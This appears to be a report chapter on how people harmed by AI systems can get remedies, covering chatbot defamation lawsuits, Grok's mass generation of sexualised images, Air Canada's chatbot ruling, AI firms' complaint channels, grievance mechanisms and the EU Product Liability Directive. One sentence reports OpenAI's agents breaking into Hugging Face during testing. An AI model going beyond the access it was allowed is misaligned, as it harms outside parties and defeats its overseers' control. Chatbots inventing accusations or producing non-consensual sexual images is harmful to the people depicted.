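Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost the first prominent suit. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said that Walters stood accused of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The lawyer Yaron Dori explains that the court gave two main reasons:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document.
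- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.

The first reason is sound when a journalist has seen several warnings, but less so when the only warning is a general disclaimer. According to the legal news service Mealey's (2026), Google nevertheless told an Illinois judge in January 2026 that the attached disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as fact.

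In September 2024, managers at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, found that Google's AI was generating the claim that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. No such suit existed, and none of the four sources Google cited mentioned Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Editing those sources would not have corrected the error. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

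The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success before suing in March 2025. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem. But one search still produced the false claim in November 2025, 14 months after Wolf River discovered it.

Wolf River has a stronger case than Walters because its customers believed the statement and because it probably doesn't count as a public figure, in which case it would have to prove only negligence. The company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but it has documented only about $388,000 in cancelled contracts. Customers who read the statement and never called would leave no record, so the true loss could be much higher than the documented amount.

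In June 2025 Google tried to move the suit from a Minnesota state court to federal court. A federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser on its AI. Few people without a large following could expect that outcome. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let his separate suit against Google proceed in July 2026.

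The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million after an AI Overview described him as a sex offender. He alleged that he had lost a concert because of the summary. Search Engine Journal reports that the summary no longer appears. 105.9 The Region's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that he ended the suit in August.

A Munich court has gone furthest, ordering Google in 2026 to remove false statements from an AI Overview or pay a fine, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. When users searched for a German publisher's name with the word "scam", the Overview said the publisher was known for dubious practices. Google's system had confused it with other companies. A search still returned a similar answer after the publisher had sent Google a formal warning, PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google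 liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports.

Google argued that it was passing on other people's content, a defence that protects ordinary search results (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). The court replied that the summary was a new statement by Google. Press coverage quoted on a blog by Currier adds a practical reason for the ruling. Someone defamed on a website can sue the website, but only Google can correct a claim that its own system invented. That seems right, and it is a good reason to make the company that runs an AI system responsible for correcting the system's false claims. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

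Removal can also be temporary. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 challenges to AI systems and found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise claimants to keep up the pressure after winning until the company has made the change. Wolf River's case supports this advice, since Google said it had fixed a claim that later reappeared.

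### Grok and the spread of sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

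On 9 January X began allowing only paying users to generate images in public replies. Five days later it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, a victim might have had to find and report dozens of posts.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image and states that the victim did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that don't comply.

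The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how fast they act, so most of the evidence on removal is older or covers a small sample:

- University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-made nude images on X in 2024 and reported half of them as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 of the first group within 25 hours and none of the second within three weeks. The people in the images did not exist, so X ignored no actual victim, but its moderators presumably couldn't tell.
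- The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images in its Grok sample that appeared to show children. On 15 January 2026, 29% were still publicly accessible on X.
- The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, whose staff report images for victims, has put its removal rate at around 90%. Platforms may respond faster to an organisation they know.

The Michigan result suggests that a legal penalty matters, because American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to remove material quickly. The new Act should therefore improve on X's earlier record. The Act's critics reasonably object that a platform facing a 48-hour deadline may delete lawful images without checking, and the Act gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal.

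The 48-hour duty also applies only after someone has published an image. In May 2026, Minnesota legislators voted 197 to one for a law meant to stop such images being made. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. xAI sued in July, days before the law was due to take effect. In September a judge again refused to block it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

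### Why removal is not compensation

Removing an image stops one source of harm but doesn't compensate the victim for her losses. Suppose a teacher finds an AI-made nude of herself online, and the platform deletes it within 48 hours. If parents have already seen it, she may need counselling and miss six weeks of work, losing $6,000 in pay at $1,000 a week. Copies may also remain in private chats, where she can't find them.

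The Take It Down Act gives her no right to sue the platform for that money. A criminal court can order the person who published the image to repay her losses, but only after police identify him and prosecutors win a conviction. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the US Senate passed in January 2026, was meant to let victims sue people who make or share such images for at least $150,000. A classmate who used a free app might be unable to pay even a small part of that.

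Some victims have therefore sued the developer. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok kept producing sexual images of her after she objected. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claim there.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel. The airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

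Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles claims of up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation and went through each element:

1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
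4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity when it was just part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

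The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision came about 15 months after the flights, which is slow for such a small sum, but Moffatt didn't need a lawyer or an expert.

Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to prove. He had a screenshot, the loss was the difference between two fares, the airline was obviously responsible for its own website, and nobody had to explain how the chatbot worked. A person defamed by a chatbot may never see the conversation or learn who read it, and has no simple way to measure the loss. Small-claims tribunals are a promising route for customers who lose money on a deployer's wrong answer, but they would help Holmen much less.

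### What five AI companies offer

The five large developers accept complaints about outputs mainly as data protection or legal removal requests. Users can also send feedback with a thumbs-down button, but they shouldn't expect a decision on their case. The forms change often. The table describes the channels the companies published in 2025 and the 48-hour limit that began in 2026.

| Company | Who may complain | Account needed | Time limit | Appeal | Money | Published figures |
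|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone whose personal data appears in ChatGPT's answers | No | Set by privacy law | Depends on local law | None offered | Government requests and child-safety reports |
| Anthropic | Anyone whose personal data appears in Claude's answers | No | Set by privacy law | Depends on local law | None offered | Banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals |
| Google | Anyone with a legal or privacy objection to a result | For some forms | Set by privacy law; 48 hours for intimate images on YouTube | Depends on local law | None offered | Government and copyright removal requests |
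| Meta | Anyone whose personal data appears in an AI answer | No | Set by privacy law; 48 hours for intimate images on its platforms | Depends on local law; separate appeals for posts | None offered | Moderation of posts |
| xAI | Anyone with a privacy request; anyone shown in an intimate image on X | No | Set by privacy law; 48 hours for intimate images on X | Depends on local law; separate appeals for posts | None offered | Moderation of posts on X |

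People without an account can complain, which is useful because many of those harmed don't have one. But they need evidence. OpenAI and Meta, for example, ask for a screenshot and the prompt that produced the answer, which a person may not have if it was a neighbour or employer who saw the false statement. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn that they may be unable to correct an inaccurate answer for technical reasons. OpenAI offers to consider removing the person's data from ChatGPT's answers instead.

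The time limit for answering a privacy request depends on where the person lives. The GDPR gives a company one month, or three in complex cases, and California gives it 45 days, which the company can double. Someone in a country without such a law can fill in the same form but can't hold the company to a deadline. Several American states require companies to offer an appeal if they refuse a request, and Europeans can go to a regulator.

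People may wait a long time for an answer even when the law sets a deadline. The Dutch complainant who learned that OpenAI had no index first asked for their data in June 2023. They got a copy in October 2024, three weeks after Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to OpenAI. The complainant said they were still dissatisfied, and OpenAI then sent a further explanation and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. When the complainant did not respond to the commission's final letter, it recorded the complaint as amicably resolved "in full". OpenAI had by then provided the requested data, but the complainant's silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

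In 2025, none of the five companies published how many people had complained about false or harmful outputs and how many had received a correction. Anthropic's figures on account appeals come closest, but they cover only users who want their accounts back.

The complaint channels also do not offer compensation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do promise to cover certain business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the models' output. These companies are therefore willing to accept some financial responsibility for their models' output when paying customers demand it, but people defamed by a chatbot lack that bargaining power.

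New European rules may not change this much. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that the chatbot faces tougher duties under the Digital Services Act. But the Act's rights to an internal appeal and an outside dispute body apply to online platforms, not search engines, and cover decisions about users' content and accounts. A person like Holmen, who objects to something the model wrote, would probably still have to rely on data protection law or sue.

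## Which mechanisms delivered remedy, and why

The Rana Plaza scheme came closest to giving every eligible person something, although it had no secured funding and could not compel any brand to contribute. Williamson's mechanism had an outside panel, free lawyers and a monitor, but after 30 months it had paid only 30% of the people whose claims it had accepted. No single feature explains these results. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that mechanisms deliver remedy when staff have little to decide before a claimant can win and the company still loses something if the remedy doesn't arrive.

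### The cases side by side

Dashes mark gaps in the published evidence discussed so far.

| Mechanism | Designer | Decision-maker | Payer | Binding on the company? | Help for claimants | Time taken | Eligible claimants who received something | Rights given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porgera | Barrick | Outside expert | Barrick | — | Adviser paid by the scheme | — | 87%, or 95% with the separate settlements | All civil claims over the assault |
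| North Mara, 2017–19 | Acacia | Committee the mine appointed | Acacia | — | Legal aid vouchers, little known | — | — | Right to sue, in earlier packages |
| Montepuez | Parties to a lawsuit | Outside panel | Gemfields | — | — | "Severe delays", no average | — | — |
| Williamson | Parties to a lawsuit | Outside panel | Petra | Apparently, after any review | Free lawyers | 30 months to pay 214 people | 30% of accepted claims, 8% of those in scope | — |
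| Rana Plaza | Companies, unions, campaigners and government | Commissioners using a formula | Voluntary donors | No duty to donate | Staff filled in forms with claimants | Last instalment after 27 months | Apparently nearly all | None |
| RSC, Bangladesh | Brands and unions, later also factory owners | RSC staff | Factory | Yes | Unions, complaint specialists | — | About half (estimate) | — |
| Platforms' internal appeals, EU | Platforms, under EU law | Platform | No compensation | Platform's own decision | — | — | About 30% of contested decisions | None |
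| Oversight Board | Meta | Board members | No compensation | Yes, on individual posts | — | — | — | — |
| EU dispute bodies | EU legislators | Certified outside body | No compensation | No | — | 65 days at the Appeals Centre | At User Rights, 69% against TikTok, under 7% against Meta | None |
| Character.AI lawsuits | Courts | The parties, by settlement | Undisclosed | Yes | Claimants' own lawyers | 15 months for Garcia | — | Probably the right to sue |
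| AI companies' complaint forms | AI companies | AI company | No compensation | Only where privacy law applies | — | Depends on privacy law | — | — |

The percentages have different denominators. Porgera's is the share of "eligible" claims, nearly all of which led to an offer, so "eligible" apparently meant "accepted". The RSC's is the share of all safety complaints, justified or not. As a share of everything lodged, the results are 51% at Porgera, about 17% at the RSC and 4% at Williamson, where many cases were unfinished. The column also doesn't show how much claimants benefited. Porgera's percentage is high, although relatives took the money from many of the women.

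### National Contact Points

Two older systems provide a larger sample. The first is the network of National Contact Points, government offices in 52 countries that hear complaints against multinational companies. They apply guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An office decides whether to accept a complaint, then offers mediation, and can publish recommendations at the end, but it cannot order a company to pay.

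The offices closed 56 cases in 2025, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They turned down 26 and helped the parties reach agreement in seven. Concluded cases took 29 months on average, about twice the recommended time. The most common reason for not reaching agreement was that the company had declined mediation.

Few offices check what happens after a case concludes. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 included plans for follow-up, but in 2025 the offices reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. Companies had carried out the recommendations fully in two of these and not at all in two others, and the office drew no conclusion in the remaining two.

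A successful complaint may not entitle the claimant to a remedy, as a case against Uber shows. An alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office in April 2021, partly about how Uber blocked drivers' accounts. Mediation never started because the parties could not agree on its terms. In May 2025 the office publicly found that Uber's practices fell short on transparency and grievance procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions. No driver could use that finding to demand lost earnings or a restored account.

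Such findings sometimes help later. In 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro, a sugar certification body, had failed to check a member accused of abuses in Cambodia. Three years later, the two sides resumed talks after the office contacted them again, and they reached an agreement. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* argues that only a small minority of offices work this well and that most have fewer than two permanent staff.

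### Development banks' complaint offices

Development banks lend money for projects such as dams, roads and power lines. Most have an office where people harmed by a project can complain. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined 2,270 complaints to 16 of these offices. Of the 1,796 closed complaints it could analyse for outcomes, 255 (14%) had led to a recorded promise of action. In 174 (10%), the bank or its client had reportedly completed at least one promise.

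The rate is higher for complaints that the offices accepted as eligible, but the study gives it as 31% in the summary and 43% in the main text. A completed promise is not necessarily a remedy for the people who complained. Of about 900 completed promises, 203 changed a bank's own policies, guidance or training, and only 53 provided compensation in cash, land or another form.

The kind of remedy promised depended on the procedure. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash, while investigations into whether the bank had broken its rules produced 169 of the 176 promises to change how the bank worked. Someone who wants cash for a lost field would therefore do better to ask for mediation, if the other side will take part.

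A complaint also counts only once in the totals, even if it covers many people who get different results. One complaint in Haiti represented more than 400 families who had lost farmland to an industrial park. By 2025, more than 50 families had received replacement land, and hundreds of others had received training or equipment.

### Does outside pressure make companies pay?

A lawsuit can force a company to open a complaint mechanism, but North Mara's record suggests that most of the pressure ends with the settlement, since Acacia lost interest in complaints once the lawsuit there was over. Lawsuits also created the mechanisms at Montepuez and Williamson, and both mechanisms were slow. In Bangladesh, a factory can lose its customers at any time until it provides the remedy, which probably explains why the RSC's orders work better.

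Lenders can lose their influence too. CAO, the complaint office for two World Bank Group institutions, reviewed 19 actions meant to address harm at individual projects. Its *Compliance Monitoring Omnibus Case Report* (2026) rated seven as implemented but only two as effective, one of which was holding regular meetings with complainants. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), one of the two institutions, had ended its investment in a Philippine bank that financed ten coal plants. Neither the bank nor the plants' owners had made the corrections identified for them, and IFC expected to do nothing more.

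But keeping the investment was not enough either, because a lender or customer has to be willing to use its influence. IFC still had money in a company running 25 Indian tea plantations, where CAO had reported serious failings in 2016. Ten years later, CAO rated one of 12 actions there as effective, and workers were still waiting for adequate houses and toilets.

### Do independent decision-makers produce better results?

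Williamson's outside panel accepted a far larger share of claims than the company at North Mara did. *Operational-Level Grievance Mechanisms* (Parejo, Salcito and Wielga, 2026) describes a counterexample at an unnamed company's mining project in rural Latin America. The company judged complaints against itself and offered no appeal, yet it ordered a remedy in 64 of 162 cases (40%), about the same share as Williamson's panel.

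The results for each department explain much of this. The company ordered a remedy in all seven complaints to its operations department and all three about contractors' behaviour, but in only two of the 15 complaints, several of them repeats, handled by its department for informal miners. The company had reported these miners' workings, as the law required, and when police closed them, it treated the closures as a police matter. It could hardly uphold the miners' complaints without questioning its own claim to the land, whereas correcting an ordinary mistake didn't require it to change its plans.

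According to *Kakuzi 2024 Independent Monitor Report Regarding Implementation*, Kakuzi, a Kenyan farming company, handles problems from its normal operations itself, while an independent process handles allegations of severe abuse. The Latin American results support this division, provided that someone outside the company can move a case between the two processes. The monitor also praises the cooperation it received at Kakuzi, but that doesn't show that claimants received a remedy.

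Independence also doesn't ensure that people get a remedy. The dispute body User Rights applies the same procedure to TikTok and Meta, but TikTok usually follows its recommendations and Meta usually doesn't. The law penalises neither company simply for ignoring a recommendation, so some companies will evidently comply without the threat of a penalty, but users of the others need rulings they can enforce.

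### Would securing the money first have helped?

A trust fund for awards would have helped at Rana Plaza, where victims had to wait for donations after the scheme had approved their awards. At Williamson, however, the IGM Independent Monitor's figures show about three times as many undelivered decisions as unpaid agreements. A trust fund might have helped the people waiting for payment, but delivering the decisions required more staff. Money set aside for a mechanism therefore has to cover running costs as well as awards.

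### Who holds the evidence, and what happens if it is missing

Meta seldom sends the Appeals Centre the evidence behind an account suspension. But platforms also control the evidence in their internal appeals, where they correct millions of decisions. A company that wants to correct a mistake can do so faster if it already has the records.

How a scheme treats missing evidence seems to matter more than who holds the records. At North Mara, the company rejected unproven claims. At the Latin American mine, complainants had to prove their case, and staff closed some files when evidence didn't arrive quickly. Porgera's scheme accepted weaker proof than a court would, and Rana Plaza's required no proof of fault. A lower standard of proof will let in some false claims, as Williamson's staff found, so it suits losses that someone can check another way.

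### Do claimants do better with their own representatives?

At Porgera, the women with their own lawyers reportedly received far more than the others. The development banks' figures show a similar advantage for complainants with outside support. Campaign groups or other civil society organisations supported 13.5% of closed complaints but 42% of those that led to promises, so about 41% of supported complaints led to a promise, compared with 9% of the rest.

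Selection must explain part of this gap, because these organisations choose which complaints to support and probably prefer strong ones. But they also know the rules. The banks' offices found 26% of unsupported complaints eligible, compared with at least 65% of supported ones. National Contact Points accepted 86% of complaints from campaign groups and 39% of those from individuals. A study of mining in four countries, published by Germany's development ministry (BMZ), also found that people need expert help to prepare such cases.

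Representation has less effect on whether banks and their clients keep their promises. They completed about 52% in supported cases and 47% in the others. Free lawyers at Williamson made little difference because they saw the decisions too late to advise anyone properly. At Rana Plaza, staff helped people claim under a simple published formula, and nearly everyone seems to have managed without a lawyer. Claimants need representatives most when they have to argue about eligibility, fault or the amount.

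### Do fixed awards help?

Rana Plaza's formula left little for staff to decide or claimants to dispute. Porgera's nearly uniform package was also easy to administer, but it ignored differences between injuries. Williamson's minimum awards failed some men because their cases were miscategorized. A schedule of awards saves time only if staff put people in the right category and claimants can challenge that choice.

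### Weaknesses of the evidence

Many of the published results measure satisfaction or paperwork. At Montepuez, people with resolved complaints were generally satisfied, but most of those still waiting were presumably not. Until September 2023, staff at the Latin American mine hurried to close cases within 15 working days, even if nobody had carried out the remedy. The company kept no log of completed remedies, so the 40% figure counts the remedies it ordered, whether or not people received them.

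Whether a remedy appears complete can depend on who assesses it. After a geothermal project displaced Maasai families at Olkaria in Kenya, World Bank managers reported that they had finished every action in their plan, including five extra houses. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed new homes and that the houses were inadequate. The complaint office had no power to monitor the result independently.

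Most evaluators also have an interest in the outcome. Barrick paid for Enodo's review, Petra appointed Williamson's monitors, and allies of the Accord wrote its most detailed assessment. The OECD reports on its own system, while Accountability Counsel campaigns for stronger complaint offices. NomoGaia, which studied the Latin American mine, took no money from the company but helped redesign the mechanism during its research. Findings that go against an evaluator's interest, such as the OECD's figures on missing follow-up, deserve more weight.

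None of these figures include the people most afraid to complain. Accountability Counsel interviewed people about 25 complaints, and interviewees described retaliation, violence or threats in 84% of those complaints. The interviews probably underrepresent communities without support and those with the worst experiences, because Accountability Counsel reached most interviewees through civil society organisations and left out some people whom an interview might have retraumatised.

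Finally, there are too few cases to tell the explanations apart. Six features that a mechanism either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and this comparison covers about 15 mechanisms or systems. The harms they deal with are as different as rape and a deleted photograph. None of them had a control group. The RSC could create one by first opening its wider complaint procedure to a randomly chosen half of its factories, and then comparing how many workers in each half recovered unpaid wages.

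## Proving what a model did and deciding who must answer

People harmed by an AI system often need records that only a company holds, and they may not know which company. Under new EU rules, if an AI product released after 8 December 2026 injures someone, a court can order its maker to hand over evidence and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. But the rules don't cover people who lost only money or reputation, and a company that has already deleted its logs may escape the presumption.

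### Why the usual evidence is missing

A harmful answer from an AI system can leave much less evidence than a shooting or a building collapse. A man shot by guards at the Williamson mine could show a doctor his scar, and Rana Plaza's victims could point to the ruins.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the answer also depends on the system's instructions, the earlier conversation and any web pages the model has just retrieved. A harmless answer to a repeated question therefore doesn't show that the first answer was harmless. Companies also replace their models often, so a claimant who sues a year later may be able to test only the current model, and the result is weak evidence about the old one.

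The original log is therefore the best evidence, but it is private, and the company or the user may have deleted it. Deletion can be legitimate, since many people want their conversations erased. Someone who wasn't part of the conversation may never have had a copy.

The harm also often depends on a person's choice. A chatbot's advice to a gunman injures other people only if he acts on it, so the developer can blame him. The claimant then has to show that the gunman would have acted differently without the chatbot, which depends partly on what he was thinking.

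### What would settle a claim

| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The exact words and their context | The user, and the company running the service |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test | The developer |
| System prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | Whether those instructions caused the error or removed a safeguard | The deployer, or the developer for its own chatbot |
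| Safety flags | Whether software had detected the danger | The developer, sometimes the deployer |
| Earlier reports of the same error | Whether the company knew | Whoever received the reports |
| Record of the human decision | Whether someone relied on the output | The deployer |

An affected stranger usually has none of these. The developer and the deployer may each lack the other's records, so one company's files may not be enough.

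*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends a continuous record that connects the source data to the model's output, the decision and the resulting action. For a refused loan, that would mean recording the applicant's data, the credit score, the bank officer's decision and the refusal letter. If the bank kept only the score and the letter, its records wouldn't show whether the officer had relied on the score or refused the loan for another reason.

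### One claim under different standards of proof

Hopkins and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital that uses two AI products. One transcribes doctors' speech into notes, and the other estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from their records. An update improves the transcription model overall but makes it worse at transcribing some medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The sepsis model uses the incorrect notes and underestimates some patients' risk, so doctors respond too slowly.

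Suppose one of these patients loses a foot. She has never used either product and doesn't know that they exist.

If the law requires fault, she must show that a company was careless, for example by releasing the update without testing it on a range of accents. She loses if the company ran sensible tests that missed the problem. If the law requires only a defect, she must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a high error rate for those doctors would be good evidence of that.

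Under either rule, she also has to prove that the error caused her to lose her foot. In many countries the test is the balance of probabilities, as it was at Montepuez, though some courts, including Germany's, require stronger proof. Suppose that 30 of every 100 similar patients lose a foot with prompt treatment and 50 with late treatment. The delay accounts for 20 of the 50 amputations, so there is a 40% chance that it caused hers, and she would lose her case. All 50 patients would lose their cases on this reasoning, including the 20 who would have kept their foot with prompt treatment.

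If 50 in 100 patients lost a foot after delayed treatment, but only 20 in 100 would have lost one with prompt treatment, the chance that the delay caused any one patient's loss would be 30 in 50, or 60%. Because that is above 50%, all 50 would win. A claimant who has only statistics therefore needs to show that the error more than doubled the risk.

A presumption determines who loses when evidence is missing, and at North Mara the complainants lost. If a court presumes a defect because a company withheld its records, the company has to prove the product was safe. That presumption helps the patient most with facts only the company can check, such as the transcription error rate. It helps less with the medical question, because the company could still use the 40% figure to show that the delay probably didn't cause her injury.

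### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and it explicitly treats software as a product, including software that people use free of charge. The patient's claim would go through these steps:

1. She goes to court with enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
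2. At her request, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable way.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she proves that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm.
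4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Withholding records leads directly to a presumption of a defect, but only indirectly to a presumption that the defect caused the harm.

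The rules give companies some reason to delete logs early. A company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include a log that it routinely deleted after 30 days. Yet claimants have three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. If the log is gone, the fifth step might still help the patient.

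The Directive deals better with human choices. A company can't reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the harm, so the transcription company couldn't pay less by blaming the doctor. After an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge, victims would still have to prove that a defect in the chatbot helped cause it, but the attacker's guilt wouldn't reduce the developer's liability. The injured person's own fault can reduce an award, and developers would probably argue this after a suicide. Contract terms can't limit liability under the Directive, so a cap like the $100 one in OpenAI's American terms would have no effect.

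Developers have two other promising defences. They can try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This is plausible for a surprising new behaviour, but much less so for an error that a test with 20 speakers would have exposed. They may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the Directive's preamble says is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is more like bad advice in a book or a fault in the software that produced it. The software comparison seems better, because nobody at the company wrote or checked the answer.

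### The start date and the state of national law

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may also bring an older product under the rules. Developers release new models often, so the rules should cover most chatbots in use fairly soon.

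Each member state had to pass its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, with less than four months to go, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress. In September, Baird (2026) gave the same figures for completed laws and drafts. In a state that missed the deadline, a claimant normally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

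National laws will also differ. Finland won't let companies use the scientific knowledge defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants. Reed Smith notes, however, that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover false accusations, discriminatory rejections or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Holmen or Air Canada's customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes the customer bear losses caused by its agent.

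In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help with some of these losses in claims under national fault rules. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, already provided a full set of rules.

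The debate was partly about harm during testing, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that members of Parliament had seen gaps in the protection of people and businesses from such experiments. The Product Liability Directive would do little in these cases, because it compensates only individuals and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service.

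It is reasonable to ask whether Europe needs another liability law before courts have tried the new one, especially as people can still sue under national law. But Kokalari's answer is weak because the AI Act's complaint procedure doesn't compensate anyone.

### The AI Act's rights to complain and to an explanation

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendments. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't require it to obtain a remedy for the complainant.

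This right has applied since 2 August 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had not yet chosen its authorities that month because a bill had lapsed at the March election. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A woman refused a loan could ask the bank what role the credit-scoring system played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the answer showed that the system had counted someone else's debts as hers, she would have a good basis for a claim.

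Article 86 also formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define these systems as high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The borrower may therefore have trouble using the right before then. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive for now, because claimants can't get a presumption of defect by showing a breach of those safety requirements.

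### Who can stop, repair, pay for and prevent the harm

In AI supply chains, the developer can blame a harm on how a customer used its model, while the customer can blame the developer's update. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, and no single participant in the patient's case can provide all of them.

| Who | Recourse: stop the harm | Repair: correct it | Reparation: compensate | Prevention |
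|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription developer | Restore the old version | Fix the model | Pay, if the error is traced to its product | Test updates on more accents |
| Sepsis model developer | Stop using dictated notes | Make the model cope better with wrong notes | Pay, then try to recover the money | Demand notice of updates |
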